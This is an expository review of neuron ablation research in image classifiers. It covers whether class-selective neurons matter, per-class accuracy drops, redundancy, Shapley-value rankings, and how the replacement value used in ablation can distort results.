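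Both results could be right. Morcos and colleagues removed one neuron at a time and measured loss, while Ranadive and colleagues removed growing groups and measured accuracy. Redundancy among the neurons of the last module could explain why their results differ. Selectivity unsurprisingly matters more in module 7, since the output layer computes the class scores directly from that module's responses. But being near the output can't be sufficient, because fc7 in AlexNet and VGG-19 doesn't show the same effect.

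### What this means for detectors in upper layers

Later summaries of the 2018 conclusion often omit the differences between layers. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* says in general terms that selectivity does not predict a neuron's contribution to generalization. That is a fair one-line summary, but the evidence that selective neurons matter less than others is strongest in early and middle layers, and the neurons that people call dog or wheel detectors are mostly in later ones.

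Results for the upper layers are mixed. More selective neurons mattered less than others in fc6, about as much in fc7 and in the later layers that Morcos and colleagues tested, and more in the last module of ResNet-50. Kanda and colleagues also examined the convolutional layers and found that more selective neurons tended to matter less in nearly all of them. The three exceptions included the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 and AlexNet's conv5, where Zhou, Bau and their colleagues had found many of their object detectors. A dog detector in conv5 may therefore matter even though selective neurons in conv2 turned out to be dispensable.

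All of these experiments ranked neurons by their selectivity for labelled classes or individual pictures. A neuron that detects dogs' heads or wheels might not score highly on either measure. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for such features and that it is unclear whether their results extend to it.

Overall accuracy can also understate how much a selective neuron matters to its class. A neuron with an index of exactly 1 outputs zero for every picture outside its class, so fixing its output at zero changes nothing for those pictures. In ImageNet, where each class has one test picture in a thousand, removing such a neuron can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every picture in that class. This limit doesn't apply to unselective neurons, and it is looser for real selective neurons, which rarely reach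 an index of 1. Still, one would expect some of the negative correlation even if every neuron were equally important for the pictures it responds to.

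## Does removing one neuron lower accuracy on particular classes?

Removing a single neuron often greatly lowers accuracy on one or two classes, even when overall accuracy hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues showed this in AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, which they trained on ImageNet and on Places. They removed neurons one at a time and measured accuracy on each class.

### Beds and waterfalls

One conv5 neuron in an AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

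A loss in one of the 365 Places classes counts for only 1/365 of the overall figure:

$$\frac{23}{365} \approx 0.06 \qquad\qquad \frac{15}{365} \approx 0.04$$

With the neuron removed, the network correctly classified 46 fewer of the 200 youth hostel images and 30 fewer of the 200 bedroom images. The youth hostels account for 0.06 percentage points of the loss in overall accuracy. The two classes together account for about 0.1 points, roughly half of the total loss.

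A second neuron in the same network responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a neuron that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, and removing a wheel neuron lowered accuracy on classes of wheeled objects. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it mainly lowers accuracy on feline classes.

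Authors pick examples like these because they are clear, so the survey of whole layers is better evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from conv5 of the Places AlexNet, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. No single removal in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, so the results are compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found.

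### Does selectivity predict the damage?

A large drop in accuracy on one class doesn't by itself show that selective neurons matter more, since removing unselective ones might cause drops just as large. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the loss of accuracy from each removal with several properties of the neuron, including its selectivity index.

The signs of their correlations are easy to misread. They report that selectivity correlates positively with the drop in overall accuracy and negatively with the maximum class drop, yet they conclude that removing a more selective neuron does less damage overall and more damage to the worst-hit class. Their conclusions fit the signs if a drop counts as a negative change, so that a loss of 23 points is −23.

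These two findings are compatible. Removing one neuron might lower accuracy on a single class by 30 points and leave the other classes unchanged, while removing another might lower accuracy on 100 classes by 1 point each. Averaged over all 365 classes, the first removal lowers accuracy by 30/365, or 0.08 points, and the second by 100/365, or 0.27 points. Ranked by overall drop, the second neuron looks more than three times as important, although its maximum class drop is 1 point rather than 30.

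The overlap score from Network Dissection, which measures how well a neuron matches a visual concept, also predicted the maximum class drop, but less strongly. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that concept-selective neurons contribute to many classes. The sum of a neuron's absolute weights predicted both the maximum class drop and the drop in overall accuracy, which may be why engineers find it useful for pruning.

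Researchers disagree about how well selectivity predicts the maximum class drop. Zhou and colleagues call the correlation particularly strong. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, call it weak and suggest that this is because the selectivity index ignores how strongly a neuron responds.

### Predicting which class will suffer

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class removing a neuron would hurt most. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. Using every conv5 neuron in three of the copies, they trained a simple classifier to predict the hardest-hit class from a neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They tested the classifier on neurons from the other two copies.

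It named the worst-hit class correctly for 195 of the 512 conv5 neurons in the two copies (38.1%). Predictions based on the correlation between the neuron's response and the probability the network gave to each class were correct for 196 neurons (38.3%), and those based on overlap with visual concepts were correct for 198 (38.7%). Averaging all three predictions gave 200 correct answers (39.1%). The best and worst methods differ by only five neurons, so their ranking means very little.

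Guessing at random among 365 classes would succeed 0.3% of the time, but that may be too low a baseline for judging the 38%. Some classes may suffer most from many different removals, and always guessing the class that most often does would then beat 0.3%, perhaps by a lot. The classifier might also have done better with more examples, since it had only 768 neurons to learn from, about two for each class.

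The 38% isn't the share of neurons whose removal lowers accuracy most on the class they respond to most, because the classifier could have learned other rules. For instance, it could have learned that a neuron with high responses to bedrooms and hotel rooms tends to matter most for youth hostels.

### How much of the largest loss is chance?

The maximum class drop tends to be too high because it is the largest of 365 noisy estimates. The network classifies the same picture the same way every time, so the noise comes from testing each class on a sample of 200 pictures.

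A rough calculation shows how far accuracy on a class could fall by chance. Suppose that removing a neuron has no systematic effect on any class and only changes the answers on borderline pictures, so that 2% of all pictures go from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. A Places class of 200 pictures then loses four correct answers and gains four on average, but these seldom cancel exactly. Among 365 classes, the one with the largest net loss would lose eight or nine correct answers, or about 4 points. ImageNet has more classes and fewer pictures in each, so its worst-hit class would lose about five correct answers out of 50, or 10 points.

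So a maximum class drop of 10 points on ImageNet might be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation on Places, where it would produce typical drops of 10 points only if removing a neuron changed the outcome for more than a fifth of all pictures, with the gains and losses nearly cancelling. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large for this kind of noise to produce, although the youth hostel class would probably lose somewhat less than 23 points on a fresh set of pictures, because its drop was the largest of 365 classes on this one.

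A comparison by Zhou and colleagues partly answers the objection. They removed random directions (weighted combinations of a layer's neurons) and measured the maximum class drop in the same way. To remove each direction, they rotated the layer's responses into new coordinates, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back.

The procedure is easiest to follow with two neurons. Suppose the bed neuron's response is 3 and the waterfall neuron's is 1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, one proportional to the sum of the responses and the other to their difference:

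$$\frac{3+1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.83 \qquad\qquad \frac{1-3}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -1.41$$

Rotating the coordinates back unchanged restores 3 and 1, so the rotation itself does no harm. Setting the second coordinate to zero before rotating back gives 2 and 2, which preserves the total response but loses the information about which neuron responded more. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction mixes all of them, and removing it changes each neuron's response slightly.

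Removing a neuron lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last group of layers in the ResNet. Both sets of drops come from the same pictures and the same number of classes, so taking the largest drop inflates both. If the drops were all noise, the two sets should have differed little.

The comparison is imperfect because the amount of noise depends on how many answers a removal changes. If removing a random direction changes fewer answers than removing a neuron, chance will inflate the largest class loss less for the random direction. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a neuron lowered overall accuracy slightly more than removing a random direction did, so the two interventions were not exactly matched. A cleaner test would use half of each class's pictures to find the class that loses the most accuracy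 and the other half to measure that loss.

The prediction experiment is stronger evidence on this point. A rule learned from three networks predicted from a neuron's responses which class would lose the most accuracy when that neuron was removed, and it also worked on two other networks. This would not happen if the worst-hit class were a matter of chance. Some classes may lose accuracy easily whichever neuron is removed, which could explain some of the rule's success. But it probably doesn't explain why removing a bed neuron lowers accuracy on bedrooms and removing a waterfall neuron lowers accuracy on waterfalls.

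### The preferred class and the worst-hit class

Leavitt and Morcos point out that in these experiments the class whose accuracy falls is not always the one the neuron is selective for. This might happen because the network has enough other evidence to recognize that class without the neuron. Suppose that removing the bed neuron lowers the "bedroom" score by 2 for every bedroom and the "youth hostel" score by 2 for every youth hostel. If bedrooms usually beat the next-best class by 5 and youth hostels by only 1, the network will still recognize most bedrooms but misclassify most youth hostels.

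A large maximum class drop shows that a selective neuron matters to some class, but not necessarily to the class the neuron is selective for. Removing a Labrador neuron, for example, could mainly lower accuracy on another class. However, Kanda and colleagues found that removing a selective neuron from a fully connected layer tended to lower accuracy on the neuron's own class.

Removing a neuron can also raise accuracy on some classes. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these gains can offset the losses and leave overall accuracy unchanged. In the examples from Zhou and colleagues, however, the overall change is small mostly because the losses are averaged over all 365 classes. The gains were slight, and the classes that gained had no evident connection to what the neuron responded to. This is consistent with chance, since the largest of 365 noisy estimates of the change in accuracy will nearly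 always be a gain.

In a small network, removing a neuron can produce a real gain in accuracy on one class. In the MNIST network that Meyes and colleagues trained, one removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. With about a thousand test images per digit, that is a net gain of about 50 correct answers, which is too many to be due to chance. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had reduced accuracy on a few digits because doing so got many more images of the other digits right.

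Variation in damage across classes is easier to see in the same network, because it has only ten classes with many pictures in each. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of four digits, by around 30 on two more, and by less than 10 on each of the others. Removing two neurons together sometimes lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of the 6s correctly after either neuron was removed, but misclassified them when both were. The drop from a single removal can therefore greatly understate how much a neuron matters to a class, and can also overstate it.

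Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks of the same design and measured how unevenly each digit's accuracy losses were spread across the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer. Accuracy on the digits 1 and 4 tended to depend heavily on a few neurons, while accuracy on the digit 2 depended more evenly on all of them. The pattern differed a good deal between networks, so which class a neuron matters for depends partly on chance during training.

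### Training changes how much one neuron matters

Zhou and colleagues also found that adding batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet reduced the maximum class drops while leaving its accuracy about the same. The standard AlexNet has no batch normalization, so their most striking figures come from a kind of network where single neurons matter more than usual. The ResNet did use it, but its neurons still mattered more to particular classes than random directions did.

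Dropout had a larger effect. It switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so the network learns to work without any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the conv5 neurons in each training batch, the maximum class drop fell sharply for every neuron in the layer. Fewer conv5 neurons matched a visual concept, and accuracy was 2% lower. The maximum class drops in the previous layer, conv4, went up.

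So a network can be nearly as accurate without relying so heavily on single neurons in conv5.

A trained network can also adapt after losing neurons. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one layer of a VGG-19 and resumed training, keeping the layers above the damaged one fixed. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was within one percentage point of its original value. They repeated this cycle until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy was still within 4 points of the original. They chose the filters without regard to selectivity and tracked only overall accuracy in this experiment, so particular classes might have recovered less well.

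### How few neurons does a class need?

Since removing one neuron can lower accuracy on a class by 23 points, that accuracy might depend almost entirely on a handful of neurons. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing conv5 neurons greedily, at each step choosing the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on a given class most. Averaged over all the Places classes, removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network classified only about half of the pictures correctly, so after ten removals it misclassified most of the class. Removing the same number of neurons at random made a negligible difference.

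The random comparison doesn't rule out chance, because only the greedy procedure searches for large losses. Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the neurons and measured the losses on the same pictures, which would exaggerate the result. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training pictures, then measured the effect of removing whole groups on pictures not used in the ranking.

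The experiment used a VGG-16 trained on Places and removed neurons from its last convolutional layer, which has 512. It scored each class by "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of the class's pictures that the network recognizes and the share of other pictures that it correctly rejects. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 0% on ski resorts and 100% on the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 100% gives informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

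| Neurons removed | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Informedness | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 0.63 | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | 0.28 | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 0.07 | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 0.55 | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the layer's 512 neurons (4%) nearly eliminated the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Removing the other 492 instead left most of that ability intact, but the network could recognize almost no other classes.

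The ski resort result was typical. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important neurons lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. The first result shows that recognizing a class depends on those 20 neurons. The second shows that they are also nearly sufficient within that layer, which the first test alone couldn't establish.

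Neurons can also matter jointly in ways that one-at-a-time ranking misses. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, rank them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It averages a neuron's contribution over many random orders of removal:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\,\right]$$

Here $V(S)$ is the accuracy when only the neurons in the set $S$ are working, and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons that come before neuron $i$ in the random order $\pi$. Suppose two neurons respond to Labradors, and the network recognizes 80% of Labradors if at least one of them is working and none if neither is. Removing one neuron alone doesn't lower accuracy, so a ranking based on removing one neuron at a time would give both a score of zero. The Shapley calculation gives 80 points to whichever neuron comes first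 in the order and zero to the other, so each averages 40 points across random orders.

Ghorbani and Zou applied this to an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, which has 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters most important for recognizing carousels reduced accuracy on carousels to 20%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. They found similarly small critical sets for the other three classes they present: zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Overall accuracy held up, partly because they had excluded from removal the 20% of filters that contributed most to it.

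They also ranked filters by their contribution to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 at random left it unchanged. The top-ranked filters tended to be in early layers, where they respond to features like colour and stripes. Class-specific filters were more common in deeper layers.

### Important neurons and selective neurons

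These experiments with groups show that a few neurons in a layer carry most of what the network needs to recognize a class, but they don't show that those neurons are class-selective. The researchers chose the neurons by how much accuracy fell without them, without using the selectivity index. The same procedure would have found the critical neurons for ski resorts even if they had responded equally to every class.

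The result could have come out differently, so it isn't circular. If all 512 neurons had contributed about equally to recognizing ski resorts, removing the top 20 would have lowered accuracy only a little, and keeping only those 20 would not have preserved it. But to find out whether the network relies on *selective* neurons to recognize a class, an experimenter has to choose neurons by their responses and then measure how much accuracy falls when they are removed. The correlations and the prediction experiment of Zhou and colleagues relate responses to lost accuracy in this way, for one neuron at a time.

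The neurons that Bau and colleagues found important to a class seem to respond to something broader than that class. Most did respond more when the class was present, but the four that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, none of which is unique to ski resorts. Across the layer, neurons important to many classes matched visual concepts better than neurons important to one class or none. A tree neuron that responded equally to 100 of the 365 scene classes and to nothing else would have a selectivity index of only 0.57, lower than that of many neurons whose removal has no effect.

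## What can an ablation miss?

Studies that remove single neurons have reached conflicting conclusions about selectivity, and Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the method may be the reason. Removing a neuron can leave accuracy unchanged even if the neuron contributes a lot to recognizing a class. Removal can also do great damage for reasons unrelated to the neuron's selectivity.

### Strong preferences and weak responses

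The selectivity index compares a neuron's class means with each other and ignores their size. Consider two neurons that each feed into one class score with an outgoing weight of 1:

| | Mean response to preferred class | Mean response to other classes | Selectivity index | Amount added to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Neuron B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

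Ablating neuron A lowers the class score by 0.01 on a typical picture of its preferred class, which will almost never change the network's answer. Ablating neuron B lowers the score by 2.0, which might often change it. On a plot of damage against selectivity, neuron A would look less important despite being more selective, but only because its responses are tiny. If they were 200 times larger, its index would still be 0.90 and it would add as much to the score as neuron B.

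A neuron's effect on the next layer depends on its response multiplied by its outgoing weights, so response size alone doesn't determine how much the neuron matters. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 200 and divide its outgoing weights by 200 without changing any class score. The neuron then responds 200 times more strongly but matters exactly as much as before. Hayne and colleagues suggested that the index predicts damage poorly because it ignores response strength, but that is only part of the explanation.

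### Redundancy

Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the Labrador score whenever a Labrador is in the picture, and the poodle score stands at 2. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. With only these two classes, the results on a picture of a Labrador are:

| Neurons working | Labrador score | Poodle score | Probability of "Labrador" | Loss |
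|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Either one | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Two neurons may detect the same class when the network needs only one of them to recognize it. Removing either neuron then leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who removes one neuron at a time and measures the drop in accuracy will give both a score of zero, even though removing both would stop the network from recognizing the class.

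Measuring the loss, as Morcos and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem. Removing either neuron alone raises the loss by about 0.3, so both appear to have some effect. But removing both raises it by 2.1, more than three times the sum of the two separate increases, so measuring the loss one neuron at a time still understates their combined effect.

Training can make neurons redundant. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network trained with dropout can become robust to it by copying information into several neurons, but that training doesn't encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires. They tested this by training MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on true labels and some on shuffled ones. Both kinds lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated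 much faster. Removing one neuron from such a network would reveal almost nothing about how much the network depends on the information in that neuron.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value averages each neuron's effect over random orders of removal, so it gives each of the two Labrador neurons half the credit for the correct answer.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this measure because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The neurons' values add up to the performance of the whole network. A neuron that never changes performance, whichever others are working, gets zero. Two neurons that are always interchangeable get equal values. If performance is the sum of two scores, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

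In experiments on Inception-v3, removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley ranking left the network no better than random guessing. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a measure based on gradients, it took about twice as many removals to do similar damage. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters reduced class accuracy to 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with conductance, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8% and 40%. On the four classes shown, the Shapley ranking was also more effective overall than ranking filters by the effect of removing each one alone, by response size or by weight size. This suggests that single removals overlook some of what filters contribute together.

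The Shapley value can still greatly understate the importance of redundant neurons. If ten neurons were interchangeable and any one was enough, each would get only a tenth of the credit. The problem is worse in a network that fails completely after losing a small share of its neurons. Suppose neurons are removed in random order and the network fails once a tenth of them are gone. A neuron with no substitute gets credit whenever it is removed before the failure, which happens in 10% of orders. A neuron with one substitute gets credit only if both are removed before the failure and it is removed second, which happens in about 0.5% of orders. Its value is a twentieth of the irreplaceable neuron's, rather than the half it would get from an even split. A low Shapley value therefore doesn't show that a neuron is idle, though a high one is good evidence that it matters.

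A small effect can also be due to the choice of test pictures. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network, SqueezeNet, to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, then removed the filters that, according to their Shapley values, lowered accuracy on a more balanced set of faces. Accuracy on the celebrity pictures fell only a little, but accuracy for black women in the balanced set rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Someone who tested only on the celebrity pictures might have concluded that these filters did very little.

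### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means fixing its output at a chosen value, and the choice of value can make an uninformative neuron look important. Suppose a neuron responds at exactly 5 to every picture and adds 5 to the Labrador score. Its selectivity index is 0, and its response carries no information about the picture. Fixing its output at zero lowers the Labrador score by 5 every time, and the network may stop recognizing Labradors. But the network has lost only a constant, and adding 5 to the bias of the Labrador score would restore it.

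Fixing the neuron at its average response would avoid this mistake, since its average is 5. Ghorbani and Zou do this when they "zero out" a filter, to preserve the average signal that later layers receive. Morcos and colleagues compared setting feature maps to zero with fixing them at their average, using a separate average for each position in each map. They tested both methods on growing groups of maps in their CIFAR-10 networks and chose zero because the average did more damage.

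Fixing neurons at their average response can do more damage than fixing them at zero. One likely reason is that many neurons are at zero most of the time after the ReLU step. A neuron that responds at 10 to frogs and at 0 to the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 has an average response of 1. Fixing it at zero changes nothing on the 90% of pictures that don't show frogs, while fixing it at 1 adds a weak frog signal to all of them. If the experimenter does the same to hundreds of neurons, the false signals add up.

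Either value can also give later layers inputs that they never received in training. Suppose a layer has ten neurons like this one, each responding at 10 to its own class and at 0 to the rest. Their responses then add up to 10 on every picture. Two neurons in the next layer take this sum as input:

- The first responds only when the sum is below 5.
- The second responds only when the sum is above 10.

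Neither silent neuron ever responds in the intact network. If the frog neuron is stuck at 0, the sum on a frog picture is 0, and the first silent neuron responds at 5. If the frog neuron is stuck at 1, the sum on a cat picture is 11, and the second responds at 1. While a neuron is silent on every training picture, ordinary training provides no information for adjusting its outgoing weights, so its sudden response could push the class scores in any direction. Some of the damage would then come from these neurons rather than from the loss of information about frogs.

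The choice of zero may also bias the comparison between selective and unselective neurons. A neuron that responds at 2 to one class and 0 to the rest has a selectivity index of 1, while one that responds at 5 to one class and 4 to the rest has an index of 0.11. Fixing the second neuron at zero lowers its response by at least 4 on every picture, even though its responses to different classes differ by only 1. Neurons with a large constant response tend to have a low index, and zero ablation tends to exaggerate their importance. This could account for some of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage that Morcos and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 network. It is hard to say how much, because they used zero in all their ablation experiments after the initial comparison.

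### Resampled and optimized values

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a network's performance. "Deletion" removes information the network was using, and only this part of the harm measures what the component contributed. "Spoofing" inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

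Resampling replaces a component's value with the one it had on another randomly chosen input. It is prone to spoofing even though every inserted value is natural. Li and Janson illustrate this with a network that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information were missing, the network should give each answer a probability of one half. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer with complete confidence, and the loss is infinite.

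One proposal is to fix the component at whichever constant does the least damage. The search for this constant starts from the component's average value and adjusts it step by step to reduce the loss. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a randomly chosen value does, on average, at least as much damage as the best constant. Any extra damage from using zero, the average value or resampling must therefore be spoofing, meaning that the replacement misleads the rest of the network.

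If a neuron always responds at 5, the best constant to replace its response with is 5, and the measured damage is zero. The average response is also the best constant when the rest of the computation is linear and damage is measured as squared error. The average is therefore a reasonable choice for the last hidden layer of a classifier, where each class score is a weighted sum of the responses. It can be a poor substitute in earlier layers, which are followed by further ReLU steps.

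Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. They ablated components larger than single neurons. They also used a method tailored to the task, which replaces each component's value with the value it takes when the sentence has different names. This method disturbs the rest of the computation less, so it is a useful benchmark.

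| Value used | Damage from the best constant as a share of damage from this value (median component) | Rank correlation with the tailored method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, then, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The rank correlations matter more for the debate about selectivity, because they show that the replacement value affects both which components look important and how much damage each removal does. If the same is true of image classifiers, a correlation between selectivity and damage could change with the replacement value. But image classifiers may behave differently. Replacing a component's output with zero in GPT-2-small did more damage than replacing it with the average, and Morcos and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps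 because zero is a common value for a ReLU neuron but not for the GPT-2-small components.

Optimizing the constant doesn't solve the redundancy problem. In the Labrador example, removing either neuron still leaves the answer correct, whatever value replaces its output. Li and Janson note that one can combine the Shapley value with any of these replacements. They also discuss dropout, which trains a network to treat zero as a sign that a neuron carries no information. In such a network, zero ablation measures deletion accurately, but training has also spread the same information over more neurons, so each removal has a smaller effect.

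### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Even if each neuron is set to a value it often takes, no input may produce that combination of values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for swaps between two inputs in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the responses of two neurons to pictures of one class never fall outside a circle of radius 1. Measured from the centre, one picture gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's response to the first picture with the second neuron's response to the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. For nearly any shape of region except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes, some swap produces a point outside the region.

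Leaving the usual range is harmless if the later layers are unaffected by the difference, for instance because their weights cancel it out. Grant and colleagues also construct a small ReLU network where it does matter. They take inputs of class B and add the average difference between classes A and B, and the network switches its answer to A. For one of the two class B inputs, the answer changes only because of a neuron that does not respond to any natural input of either class, so the switch alone does not show that they have found how the network recognizes A.

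This constructed example shows that a large effect can be misleading even when it is the effect the experimenter expected. It doesn't show that hidden routes of this kind have distorted any particular study of image classifiers, and the measurements on real networks come from language models. An intervention can also appear harmless on the inputs tested but change the answer on others, so a small effect doesn't guarantee that later layers are in their usual state.

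### Restoring neurons instead of removing them

Experimenters can also run the test in reverse. They disturb the whole network, for example by adding noise to the input, then restore selected neurons to their undisturbed values. If performance recovers, those neurons carry useful information.

Restoring silenced neurons can reveal redundant neurons that ablation misses, but it can miss neurons that work only in combination. Suppose a disturbance silences both Labrador neurons, so that the Labrador score is 0 and the poodle score is 2. Restoring either neuron raises the Labrador score to 3 and corrects the answer, even though removing either one from the intact network did not change the answer. If the poodle score were 5, the network would need both neurons to answer Labrador. Removing either one from the intact network would then change the answer, but restoring only one after the disturbance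 would not correct it.

In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) used restoration to test selective neurons directly. They studied SARMAE, a vision transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of radar images. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise caused by interfering echoes. They generated artificial scenes, added speckle, and measured how much the speckle lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene.

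Thirty-eight neurons responded selectively to speckle, and 36 of them remained selective when most of the image was hidden. These neurons mostly tracked the skewed distribution of brightness values that speckle produces. Restoring all 36 to their noise-free values made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% of the lost correlation.

Restoring 64 other neurons in the first layer recovered 44.1% on new scenes. Singh and Krishna chose them by using gradients to estimate how much restoring each neuron would improve the reconstruction. Random sets of 64 recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. Restoring the 64 first-layer neurons whose responses changed most under speckle noise recovered 29.1%, so a neuron's response to the noise partly predicted its usefulness, but less well than its estimated effect on the output.

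A large change to 64 neurons might improve the reconstruction regardless of which values are inserted. One experiment tested this by inserting noise-free values from a different scene and matching the size of the change. The correct scene's values recovered 44.4% of the loss, while the other scene's values made the reconstruction worse, with a recovery of −20.2%. The useful neurons were therefore carrying information about the particular scene.

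Restoring the 64 might still have worked by correcting the selective neurons further along. Singh and Krishna restored the 64 again while holding the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. This shows that the selective neurons didn't need to change for the reconstruction to recover, but the network may still need them, since neurons held at their noisy values still contribute to later layers.

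Speckle is a corruption, not a class, so these results are only indirect evidence about class-selective neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to Labradors carries information about the correct label, which a neuron that tracks noise need not do. The study is better evidence against the general assumption that the neurons most selective for something are the right ones to change.

Even the 64 useful neurons helped with only some tasks. When Singh and Krishna trained a simple classifier to recognize types of land cover from SARMAE's responses, speckle lowered its average precision from 47.75 to 28.22 points. Restoring the entire first layer raised average precision by 4.28 points, but restoring the 64 neurons made no clear difference.

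## Does removing groups of selective neurons show what single removals do not?

Removing a group of neurons can expose information that a network stores in several places, which single removals miss. Selective neurons have mostly looked more important in these experiments. In small fully connected networks, a layer's more selective neurons matter more than the rest. In large convolutional networks, the selective neurons that matter are mainly those that also respond strongly. In some recent models, removing a group selective for a broad category, such as faces, impairs recognition of that category and has little effect on the others.

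In these experiments, unlike the one on ski resorts, researchers chose the neurons by their responses and not by the damage their removal caused.

### Ranking across a network and within a layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied fully connected networks. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They averaged results over 50 networks each for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, so that no single training run would decide the outcome.

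They reduced each neuron's response to "on" or "off" and ranked the neurons by three quantities. Entropy measures how much a neuron varies, so it is zero for a neuron that is always on or always off. Mutual information measures how much the neuron's state reveals about the class. The third quantity, Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity, measures how far the odds of the neuron being on shift when the picture belongs to a given class, and takes the class with the largest shift:

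$$\max_{y} \sum_{t} P(t \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}$$

Here $y$ is a class and $t$ is the neuron's state. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for frogs and nothing else is on for 10% of all pictures and 100% of frog pictures, so its KL selectivity is $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits. For idealized neurons, the measures compare as follows:

| Classes that switch the neuron on, out of 10 | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) |
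|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A neuron that is on for everything except frogs gets the highest KL score, because the image must be a frog when the neuron is off, but it scores near the bottom on the selectivity index. A result about KL selectivity therefore may not hold for the selectivity index.

Amjad and colleagues first pooled the neurons of both hidden layers in the MNIST networks and removed them in order of mutual information, starting with the lowest. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed neurons at random. Ranking neurons by KL selectivity gave a similar but weaker pattern. These initial results agree with Morcos and colleagues, since the uninformative neurons seemed to matter more.

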